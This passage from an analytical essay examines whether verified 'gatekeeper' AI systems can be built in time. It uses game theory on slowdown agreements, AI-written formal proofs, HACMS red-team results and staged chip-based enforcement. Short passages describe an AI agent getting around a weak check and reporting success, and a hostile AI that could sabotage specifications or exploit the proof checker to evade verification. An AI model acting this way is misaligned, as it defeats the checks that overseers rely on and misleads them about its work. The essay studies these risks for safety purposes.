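Frontier AI has more than two developers. Suppose that a single racing developer is enough to ruin the agreement for everybody else, and that each of the others will choose safe with probability *q*, independently. With *n* players, the condition becomes

$$q^{\,n-1}\geq 0.57.$$

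Three players would each need to be about 75% sure that each of the others would comply, six players 89% sure, and ten players 94% sure. Six is a realistic number, since six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). If a signatory to a much stricter agreement thought each of the other five was 80% likely to comply, it would see only a 33% chance that all five would.

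This calculation is probably too pessimistic in some respects. It keeps the two-player payoffs, but in an open race among six, each company would have a smaller chance of winning, so racing would be less tempting. The companies' decisions are also unlikely to be independent. A frightening incident or a joint announcement could move all of them at once, which would bring the requirement closer to the original 57%. Still, an agreement that rests on trust alone gets harder to sustain with every additional company or country that could break it.

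### Cheating, disagreement and ten years of waiting

The players in the model choose openly and only once. In reality, a developer could sign the agreement and keep training an unrestricted model in secret. A developer who accepts Dalrymple's figures wouldn't want to cheat a partner who was keeping to the deal, because cheating would lower their payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. Secrecy would still weaken the agreement, because it gives each developer a reason to doubt the other, and modest doubt is enough to make the agreement fail.

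Developers who see less danger have more reason to cheat. For a developer who puts the accident risk at 10%, undetected cheating is worth 0.89. If the rival finds out early enough to resume development and make the race even again, cheating is worth only about 0.50, which is less than complying. On these figures, the developer should comply if it thinks there is at least a 59% chance that a rival would catch it in time.

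This is the best version of the self-interest reply because nobody has to punish a cheat. If one side cheats, the other stops holding back. This works even between players who think there is no accident risk, since an even race without accidents is worth 0.55 on average, less than the 0.66 from mutual restraint. It doesn't work on a player who is confident of winning, since an open race with no accident risk and an 80% chance of victory is worth 0.82. But for evenly matched developers, the third premise of the circularity argument looks too strong. They would need a reliable way to monitor each other more than they would need an enforcer.

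Dalrymple also assumes that both players see the same risk, but real developers disagree about it. If one thinks the accident risk is 50% and the other thinks it is 20%, the second will race unless it fears detection, and the first, knowing this, should race too. One optimist is enough to start a race, and so is a widespread suspicion that one exists. A safety-minded company therefore needs to know what its rivals believe, which is harder to observe than what they do.

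If the work stays on schedule, holding back becomes easier with time, because less of the restricted period remains. A player would rather race if the accident risk is below a threshold, which is 34% with ten years left, 20% with five, and about 1% near the end. If the researchers announce after five years that they still need ten more, the threshold returns to 34%. With the original returns and accident risk, cooperation stops being stable once the expected wait exceeds about 17 years.

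The accident risk may fall as well, partly because safety researchers would use the time to improve mainstream AI. In the model, this can make things worse. Suppose both players' estimate of the risk drops from 50% to 30% early in the agreement. Racing is now each player's best choice. They abandon an arrangement with an accident risk of 0.6% for one with a risk of 30%, and each player's expected payoff falls from 0.66 to 0.39. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a related danger as a "valley" that an AI system can enter when its alignment improves, because of harm to other people. Ordinary safety research is still worth doing, but if an agreement rests on fear, the verified systems need to be finished before the fear fades, or the agreement needs some other support by then.

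### Certificates that a rival can check

Trust between competitors need not be a matter of goodwill. Some of it could come from the open proof-checking platform that Dalrymple wanted.

Suppose two countries have agreed on a safety specification and a world model. One of them wants to deploy an AI, and sends the other a certificate that the AI meets the specification. The second country runs the check on its own computers, with a checker that its own experts have verified, so it doesn't have to believe the first country's officials or rely on inspectors the first country chose. A certificate that passes is evidence that the first country has chosen safe, so it raises *q*. The second country can also repeat the check whenever the system changes, which raises the chance of catching certain kinds of cheating.

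However, the certificate has to apply to the system actually in use, and anyone who didn't produce the proof needs good reason to think it does. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann lists this among the open problems. Developers will also want to keep commercial and military secrets, so the second country may not be allowed to see the AI. Ammann points to zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and to confidential computing, which keeps data protected while a machine is processing it. She expects both to need a lot of adaptation for this purpose.

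Even a perfect certificate covers only the system a developer declares, so it can't rule out a second, undeclared system in another data centre. To find one, rivals would need to know where large collections of chips are and what is running on them, which is a problem for treaty inspectors.

Timing is an even bigger difficulty. The players have to decide whether to hold back at the start of the slowdown, when nobody can yet produce a certificate for a frontier AI system, because the slowdown is meant to provide time to develop that ability. A demonstration on an electricity grid could come earlier and would show that the method works. It might persuade a developer that safe AI is closer and more profitable than it had assumed, but a certificate for a grid controller would give the developer no evidence about what a rival laboratory is training.

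So certificates could help maintain an agreement in its later years, but they can't supply the trust that gets it started. If that trust had to come from certificates, the plan would again be circular, though more mildly, because it would depend on verified evidence instead of a verified enforcer. But the trust can come from other sources, such as outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier company give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step for making commitments verifiable and compared it with bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with outside evaluators. Their access provides much weaker evidence than a proof, but it is available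 now. Admitting evaluators also sets a company back far less than stopping, so a company can do it first without falling to the 0.08 that a lone safe player gets.

### What developers and governments say about the risk

In 2026, leading developers began to talk about the race in terms close to Dalrymple's. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of the largest AI laboratories, including several senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they wanted an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for this.

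Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave the usual diagnosis, that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. This is also true of a stag hunt. A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt differ in what a lab would do if it were sure the others had slowed.

In a June 2026 statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also wanted assurance that nobody could use the slowdown to get ahead in secret. Those are the preferences of a player in a stag hunt. OpenAI was more reserved, and argued that same week that democratic governments should ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By September, however, the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google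 DeepMind had all endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within hours of its publication (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

Statements like these are easy to make, and some people doubted them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and suggested that a refusal would show they were only after favourable regulation. The model is a reason to reject this test. In it, a developer that sincerely prefers mutual restraint still does badly by slowing down alone, getting 0.08 instead of 0.28, so we could not tell from a refusal whether it was sincere.

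Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. On Dalrymple's figures, a leader has more to lose from an agreement than a company that is behind, which makes Anthropic's offer to slow down more credible. But he assumes that the players share the benefits almost equally, so his figures don't account for a critic's worry that the leader wants a slowdown because it might preserve its advantage.

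More seriously, the developers are offering much less than the model requires. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting model training or technical progress, and he thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Dalrymple's safe player gives up about five-sixths of its returns for a decade, so support for pacing is weak evidence that developers would accept that sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and added that the right choices could make the risks very small. A developer that believes this about its own work is probably below the 34% threshold, and would accept Dalrymple's terms only if it expected detection.

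Amodei seems sincerely worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but far less severe than the accident the model's players fear, which would reduce the value of winning to zero. No public statement from these companies gives a figure that could directly replace Dalrymple's 50%, and their actions suggest that most of them still see losing as the more immediate danger.

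Between countries, there is even less sign of the necessary trust. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. This is how a player behaves when it expects the other side to race. Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China. The American government doesn't seem to share the developers' alarm either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House accord as an instruction to developers to press ahead, project optimism and regulate themselves. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could give each side a little more information about the other.

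Self-interest might therefore support a modest slowdown among a few American companies that can inspect one another. But the ten-year agreement in Dalrymple's thesis would have to include governments that have not said they fear an accident more than they fear losing. Keeping those governments in the agreement while the gatekeeper was being built would take more than self-interest.

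## The view that faster AI makes the slowdown unnecessary

Perhaps researchers could finish the gatekeeper without a slowdown, so nobody would have to enforce one. The first premise of the circularity charge is that a verified system takes longer to build than an unrestrained race allows. When Dalrymple and others made their plans, experts needed years to write a machine-checked proof about serious software. If frontier AI can do that in weeks, the race may produce the tools needed to finish the gatekeeper in time.

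There is good reason to expect AI to be especially useful for proof work. Developers improve their models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. A proof checker can always do this, so proof might speed up more than other research, including the research that makes AI more dangerous. The reply depends on that difference, because a gatekeeper has to be ready before the danger arrives, and being ready sooner than people once expected does not guarantee that.

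### ARIA's change of course

ARIA has already acted on part of this argument. Its 2024 programme included a machine-learning part, in which a dedicated team would develop specialised AI to help write world models and search for proofs. ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025, when applications were about to close. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would arrive soon "by default", through ordinary commercial progress. The cancellation came after he told colleagues they would probably select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

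ARIA then also cancelled the planned second round of funding for uses such as electricity grids and turned to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects. The original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That aim assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA said the pace of progress had proved this assumption false. A company has less reason to accept a gatekeeper's restrictions if its competitors can use an equally powerful model without them.

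Ammann's May 2026 thesis completed the change. She moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. She also gave the programme a new goal, societal resilience (making society harder to harm), because she thought timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the control systems of power grids and waterworks. These systems used to communicate over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where AI is making sophisticated attacks available to more people.

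ARIA therefore concedes that an important part of the technical work doesn't need a slowdown, which weakens the first premise. It also concedes that the agreement in Dalrymple's most optimistic scenario probably won't come in time. But that doesn't mean a gatekeeper will be ready in time. Dalrymple gave the shorter time before AI changes society as one reason for moving to software, where researchers can get results sooner. If he and Ammann had expected the race to produce a finished gatekeeper before dangerous AI, they would have had little reason to retreat from the larger goal. They avoided the circularity mainly by choosing work that is useful without an agreement.

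The new course may also speed up the race a little. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted to keep the machine-learning work secret. By late 2025 he was offering the toolkit to frontier laboratories as a source of hard training tasks, so that their next models would be better at formal reasoning. Those models would then be better at using the toolkit, and probably at other things.

### Proofs in weeks

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem, a verification start-up, released machine-checked security proofs that Anthropic's model Claude had written for 123 open-source software libraries. By comparison, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

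The new proofs started from fuzz tests, short programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks. For each one, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

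The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, an open chip design, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. It may not hold for an application that uses the same library in ways the test program doesn't. The proofs also don't establish that the library's output is correct. An image library that turned every photograph into a black square could pass unless a test checked for that. In some cases, Claude also had to repair the code before it could prove anything.

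The seL4 team proved something much stronger. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe the kernel as about 8,700 lines of code that do exactly what the specification requires, for every input. Comparing 20 person-years with a few weeks therefore exaggerates how far the cost of the same proof has fallen. A more useful figure is the 20- to 40-fold fall in the cost of this kind of assurance reported in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software that AI agents both wrote and verified.

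Some of the bounds are already widening. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips, and x86 code is much harder to reason about than RISC-V code. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives the example of a basic text-comparison routine that takes 14 instructions in a common RISC-V version and 316 in the version that the x86 test machine used. Leip's group began in mid-September 2026, combining frontier models with expert guidance, and by 30 October it had published a proof covering a complete run of an x86 program under Linux. The proof assumes the exact processor in the group's test machine, and it allows the program to crash during startup.

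Other groups report similar progress. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that takes only hours to verify cryptographic code already in use, once it has a statement of what the code should do and a library of trusted facts. Microsoft is rewriting its core cryptographic library, and Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on it, as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." In mathematics, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to produce such a proof. Claude's version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

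So proof-writing probably won't be what delays a gatekeeper. But in all these projects, people could say fairly precisely what they wanted to prove. They already had the statement of Fermat's theorem, and they knew what a crash was. A gatekeeper for an AI that acts in the world also needs a model of that world and a definition of harm.

### The time available is shrinking too

The models that write proofs are also getting better at AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that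 the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

METR also examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the acceleration. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

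According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. The speed-up is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. By a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz accepts that the estimates could be wrong, or that progress could hit bottlenecks. But if the extrapolation is even roughly right, a gatekeeper that arrives in five years will probably be late.

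### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that finishing a gatekeeper would take ten years at the old pace. Six of those years go on proof and code. The other four go on modelling, writing the specification, human review and persuading people to adopt the result. AI then makes proof and code ten times faster and leaves the rest alone. The time remaining is

$$\frac{6}{10}+4=4.6\ \text{years}.$$

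Doing more than half the work ten times faster makes the whole project only 2.2 times faster. Even if proofs and code took no time, the project would still take four years. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component can speed up a computer.

Whether 4.6 years is soon enough depends on when somebody could build catastrophically dangerous AI. Suppose that would have taken six years at the old pace.

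| What gets faster (illustrative) | Gatekeeper ready | Dangerous AI possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 6 years | 4 years late |
| Proof and code, 10 times | 4.6 years | 6 years | 1.4 years early |
| Proof and code, 10 times; AI development, 2 times | 4.6 years | 3 years | 1.6 years late |
| Everything, 2 times | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years late |
| Proof and code, 10 times; everything else, 2 times | 2.6 years | 3 years | 0.4 years early |

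The second row shows the case that supporters of this reply hope for, in which the gatekeeper is ready in time because AI speeds up only the defence. In the third row, AI development also doubles its pace, as METR estimates has happened at Anthropic, and the gatekeeper is late again.

The fourth row illustrates a general point. Let *W* be the time the gatekeeper needs at the old pace and *D* the time until the danger. If AI speeds up the first by a factor of *k* and the second by a factor of *m*, the gatekeeper comes first when

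$$\frac{W}{k}<\frac{D}{m}.$$

If *k* and *m* are equal, they cancel, and the condition is *W* < *D*, as it was before anyone had AI to help. A project that would have lost the race without AI still loses it, although the delay shrinks, from four years to two in the example.

Faster AI can therefore shorten the slowdown that a gatekeeper needs, but some slowdown is still necessary. A government may find it easier to hold developers back for 1.6 years than for four, although the same progress can make limits on computing power harder to maintain.

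The last row depends on the slower work of modelling, specification, review and adoption. With AI development at twice its old pace, the gatekeeper is ready in time only if that work also becomes at least 1.7 times faster. Current models are weakest at tasks that resemble some of this work. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, which, like writing a specification, involves deciding what should count as success. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

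That weakness may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues also found improvement on hard-to-score tasks. An AI that could replace the best researchers could presumably write a decent model of a power grid. But it might also be able to build the dangerous AI, the difficulty Kolly and Segerie raised about Dalrymple's early plan. Some of the remaining work would take time however clever the AI was. Engineers can compare a model of peak winter demand with a real winter only once a year, and regulators may want results from more than one winter.

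These proportions could be wrong. If proof and code made up nine of the ten years, the same tenfold speed-up would leave 1.9 years, and the gatekeeper would be ready before even the faster date. Nobody has measured the split for a gatekeeper that controls AI across a whole economy. For a narrow application, such as a verified firewall, the work other than proof and code may be quite small, so the reply is much more convincing there.

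### Building a gatekeeper with AI that nobody trusts

AI could speed up the modelling and specification too, but only if people were willing to rely on its work. They don't need to trust it to write proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones, as Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction*. Dalrymple adds that this makes cheating harder during training. A model has to cover every case to satisfy a proof checker, so it can't succeed just by learning to pass a particular set of tests.

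Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Nobody has to read them, because Lean checked the proofs against an approved specification before accepting them. People do have to trust Lean itself and about 26,000 lines, roughly 1/250 the length of the proofs, which contain the specifications and a formal account of how the processor executes instructions.

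A hostile AI would therefore attack the 26,000 lines, or Lean itself. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, notes that people already discuss whether a language model could have exploited a flaw in Lean's core to pass off a false proof. Independent checkers can reduce that risk, but they can't help if the formal model or the specification is wrong, because they would all correctly accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

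Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers asked an AI to translate a deliberately false algebraic claim into a formal statement. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI's version specified that *x* was a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number makes 3ˣ equal to 5, so the statement applies to nothing. That makes it logically true, and a proof checker will accept a proof of it. A specification for a power grid could go wrong in the same way. If it contained weather assumptions that could never all be true at once, any controller would satisfy it, including one that caused blackouts.

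Mistakes in the formal model can be just as hard to notice. Another team asked Claude to write a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database program. Claude returned roughly the textbook version of the method Etcd is based on, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with the actual program. Tolmach and Klaus report that formal models written by frontier AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

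Even a correct specification can leave out something important. Leo de Moura, the chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean, says a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a common compression program. It also proved that, for files under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. kirancodes, who examined the result, calls it an impressive landmark. But the theorem covers only files that the program itself has compressed, so it guarantees nothing about a file that an attacker has made in some other way.

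People make these mistakes as well. Symbolic Software (2026) found a wrong rounding constant in the mathematical specification for part of a verified encryption library. Symbolic Software was in an open dispute with the company behind the library, but it identified the exact line, so others could check. In the project behind *The Prover Is the Judge*, one component mixed up the order of data when deriving a cryptographic key and still passed every proof. An AI agent in the same project got around a weak check and then reported success.

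Most of these look like ordinary errors. An AI trying to sabotage the gatekeeper could choose an error that reviewers were likely to miss, such as omitting from the grid model that two substations depend on the same telephone line. A proof based on that model would be valid and the checker would approve the controller, but both substations would go down together when the line failed.

Engineers can catch wrong models by running a program and its formal model on the same inputs and comparing the results. They can also verify compiled code directly, as Leip's group and Chaudhuri and colleagues did, which removes the need to trust the compiler. For physical systems, Ammann wants monitors that compare incoming measurements with the model's predictions and raise an alarm when they disagree. These methods work best where people can observe the system often and a mistake does limited damage. Nobody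 has a description of how a superhuman AI might affect a country that is comparable to a processor's manual, which defines what each instruction should do. A monitor that detects the model's error only during a catastrophe would also be too late to prevent it.

Human review is therefore still essential, and faster AI makes it harder for reviewers to keep up. Ammann is funding research into tools that would let a small team audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents. These tools might highlight hidden assumptions or construct cases where a specification permits something nobody wants. If they work, review could become several times faster, but reviewers would be relying partly on AI that they also have to be wary of.

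Ammann acknowledges this dependence. Her plan assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up the work without people having to trust them blindly, but she says how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of her open questions is whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A gatekeeper that took 4.6 years from the end of 2026 would be ready in mid-2031, after the period she asks about.

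If models stay steerable, researchers can use them to draft world models, criticise one another's drafts and look for gaps in specifications, which makes the last row of the table plausible. If the models don't stay steerable, the proof checker still lets people use them safely for proofs, provided they are sealed off, but people would have to do the modelling and specification themselves or with weaker AI. In the example, the gatekeeper would then take 4.6 years again, and would be ready 1.6 years after somebody could have built the AI it was meant to guard against.

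## The view that partly finished verified systems can do some of the enforcing

A verified system would have many parts, and engineers could finish some of them years before the rest. The circularity charge depends on the assumption that the whole system would be ready at once. A small verified part might enforce a modest limit on AI development, which would give engineers time to build a larger part that enforces a stricter limit. Only the first part would have to be finished without help from a slowdown.

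Dalrymple and colleagues expect useful partial successes even if the most ambitious kinds of guaranteed safe AI never work. Their examples include provably secure software, geofencing (which keeps a machine inside a permitted area), remote kill switches, and verified sensors. They recommend several layers of protection because any one of them may fail.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro propose securing nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories against hostile AI first, then the chips that run advanced AI, along with the factories and supply chains behind them. Securing weapons and laboratories could stop a hostile AI from seizing them, but it gives nobody control over AI developers. Securing chips does give that control, so a government that wanted to slow AI development would have reason to start on them at least as early.

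### A helicopter that attackers couldn't take over

Verified parts have already held up against skilled attackers. From 2012 to 2017, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) to protect vehicles from hackers. It began by giving a red team (professional attackers) six weeks with a small quadcopter drone, its documentation and its source code. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team could connect to the drone in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the drone themselves.

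Researchers then rebuilt most of the drone's software. They proved that the new software had none of the memory errors that hackers often exploit, and that it would discard any message without valid credentials. Sixteen months into the programme, they gave the drone back to the red team, which spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed.

The next test is more relevant to enforcement. The researchers divided one of the drone's computers into two compartments and used seL4, the verified operating-system core, to keep them apart. One compartment held the verified code for security and communications, and the other ran ordinary Linux and an unverified camera program. This time the red team started with full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment and attacked the rest of the drone from there during flight. They destroyed the camera program, but the drone kept flying normally.

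Boeing set up its Little Bird helicopter in a similar way, and the red team couldn't disrupt it either. Ammann's 2026 thesis calls it a manned helicopter, but according to DARPA it is the unmanned variant of a crewed model and still has room for two pilots. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which the helicopter flew its whole course by itself. A safety pilot was on board, as US regulators required, but never touched the controls.

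In the last phase, the helicopter received a verified geofence that overrides its other software if it is about to leave its permitted zone. The geofence worked even when a maintenance worker loaded malicious software, and when a camera arrived with malicious software already installed.

A rented AI data centre has a similar layout. The customer fully controls its share of the machines, while the owner's software measures and limits what the customer uses. HACMS suggests that engineers could protect this software from a hostile customer without verifying any of the customer's code. The protected software would provide some enforcement and would be far easier to build than a gatekeeper.

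But HACMS assumed that attackers had no physical access and that the hardware worked correctly. Those assumptions are reasonable for a customer who rents computing power remotely. A frontier developer that owns its data centre can open the cabinets, replace components and cut cables. Its machines would therefore need tamper-resistant hardware as well as verified software, and HACMS provides no evidence about such hardware.

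Good results also took a long time to spread. DARPA reports that parts of the US government and of industry have adopted HACMS tools. But it did not announce plans to use tools of this kind on the MQ-9 Reaper, one of the Air Force's main drones, until June 2025, eight years after the programme ended (*Accelerating cyber resilience*, 2025). Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, admits that formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind such proofs, have never become standard in industry. She mainly blames their cost, which AI is now reducing.

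### A firewall and eight security projects

Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA. Dalrymple cited her programme when he described his verified firewall to ARIA. He had radar and air traffic control in mind for it, as well as power grids and waterworks. In a control room, such a firewall would presumably discard every message that didn't come from an authorised sender, as the HACMS code did on the drone.

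A firewall also suits old equipment. Operators of critical infrastructure often can't replace their control software or switch it off for long, so ARIA favours components that they can add at the edge of an existing system. In its call for proposals, published in May 2026, ARIA asks teams to work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify something for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and they choose a new target in the last week. Early targets should be useful in themselves and prepare the team for harder ones, a progression ARIA calls a "tractability ladder".

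ARIA is funding eight security projects with a total of £22 million, until November 2027 at the latest. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Some of the example targets in the call deal with AI directly. One is a verified environment in which each AI agent holds digital tokens for the files, tools and network addresses it may use. The agent can't forge tokens, so anyone who hijacks the agent gets only the powers it already had. Another is a proof that everything an AI produces passes through a fixed series of checks before it reaches the outside world. The proof wouldn't establish that the checks recognise harmful output.

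Both of these are partial gatekeepers in the checking role, so they restrain only the AI of operators who choose to install them.

### Protecting victims and restraining developers

A verified firewall makes a power station harder to attack, but it doesn't slow down AI training runs. Several of the other early parts have the same limitation, as this comparison shows.

| Verified part | Whom it restrains | Does it limit AI development? |
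|---|---|---|
| Firewall for a power station | Outside attackers | No |
| DNA synthesiser that rejects dangerous orders | The machine's customers | No |
| Security for a laboratory's AI models | Thieves, including rival developers | Only for those who would have stolen a model |
| Environment that contains AI agents | The operator's own agents | No |
| Data-centre software that applies a computing cap | Customers who rent computing power | Yes |
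| Chips that refuse unapproved work | Everyone who uses those chips | Yes |

The parts that only protect victims can still delay the danger. The acute risk period depends on how vulnerable the world is, as well as on how capable AI is. If an AI can no longer break into the power grid, a careless developer's AI would have to be more capable to do the same damage, and it would take longer to develop.

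How long this delays catastrophe depends on the other routes to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI could bring down a country's power grid in two years or help somebody make a deadly virus in three. A firewall that protects the grid until year six would delay a grid attack by four years but catastrophe by only one, because the virus is possible in year three. To delay catastrophe further, somebody would have to secure DNA synthesisers too, and then block the next available route.

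Even within cybersecurity, proofs can prevent only some attacks. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from attacks that involve methods such as tricking staff or tampering with a supplier's products, which a proof about the victim's software does not prevent.

Gaps in a specification matter here too. According to *Provably safe systems*, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A lock proven to open only for valid credentials would still have opened for anyone who typed eight zeros.

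Security for a laboratory's own models doesn't limit what the laboratory can train, but it stops rivals from catching up by theft. It could also make a slowdown easier to accept, because a leading company that paused would have less reason to fear that someone would steal its model and continue the work. This is probably the most useful early part that developers would install voluntarily, since it protects their property.

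### A chip that refuses to run

Chips can restrain developers more directly. In the design proposed in *Provably safe systems*, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. Regulators write a specification of what a chip may run. The manufacturer builds it into secure circuits on the chip, along with a small proof checker.
2. A developer writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. AI can help with both. Computer scientists call the result "proof-carrying code", an idea that George Necula developed in the 1990s.
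3. The developer loads the program and its proof onto the chip.
4. The checker examines the proof before the program starts. If the proof is valid, the chip runs the program, and otherwise it refuses.
5. Anyone who wants to change the specification has to satisfy a second built-in rule, which might require votes from several named parties.

The last step matters for a staged plan because regulators could use it to tighten the limits on chips already sold. It also makes the voting rule an obvious target, since anyone who controlled that rule could shut down computers worldwide.

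Regulators could start with a version of this chip that limits how many operations a program may perform, without having to establish that an AI is safe. Proving that a program stays within that limit involves only the program and the chip, so it requires no world model, which may be the part of a gatekeeper that takes longest to build.

An even simpler version could work without proofs about the program. Tegmark and Omohundro say their secure hardware could also check digital signatures, which computers already do routinely. A regulator could sign a licence for a fixed amount of computing. The chip would count its operations and stop when the allowance ran out, unless the regulator had issued a new licence.

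An expiring licence has an advantage over a remote kill switch because a chip that needs regular permission to continue will stop if it is disconnected. A kill switch works only if its command arrives. The HACMS researchers proved that their drone would eventually act on any valid command it received, but Fisher and colleagues point out that jamming can stop a command from arriving. A developer could defeat a kill switch in a data centre just as easily by disconnecting the cable.

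Counting computation is harder when a training run uses thousands of chips, because each chip can measure only its own share of the work. A limit on the whole run would require the chips to exchange tamper-proof totals, or to block connections to more than a set number of other chips. The limit also has to distinguish a large training run from many small jobs for different customers, which together may use as much computing power.

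Current chips do only a little of this. Nvidia's data-centre chips, from the H100 onwards, can sign a report about their firmware and security settings with a key stored in the chip. A remote customer can use the report to check that the chip is genuine and correctly set up. Nvidia added this feature to protect customers' data, and it doesn't stop the chip from running without a licence or a proof.

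### Each stage has to buy time for the next

For the sequence to work, each stage must buy at least as much time as the next one takes to build. Let *D* be the number of years until somebody could build catastrophically dangerous AI if nothing restrained them. Let *b*ₖ be the time it takes to build and install stage *k* after the previous stage comes into force, and let *g*ₖ be the number of years by which stage *k* postpones the danger. The sequence stays ahead if

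$$b_1\leq D\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_k\geq b_{k+1}$$

for every stage except the last. A sequence can survive a stage that falls slightly short if earlier stages have left some time to spare.

The figures in this example are invented. Dangerous AI is two years away. The first stage, verified meters in rented data centres, takes a year and postpones the danger by three years. Chips that need a licence take another three years, and finished gatekeepers, with chips that require proofs, take four more. The licensed chips postpone the danger by a further four years in the first version of the example and by two in the second.

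| Stage (invented figures) | In force | Danger arrives, first version | Danger arrives, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | Now | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| Verified meters | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 5 |
| Chips that need a licence | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year 7 |
| Finished gatekeepers | Year 8 | One year to spare | One year too late |

The second version stalls even though its first two stages work as intended. A staged plan is therefore hard to judge while it is under way, because its early stages can succeed even if the plan finishes too late.

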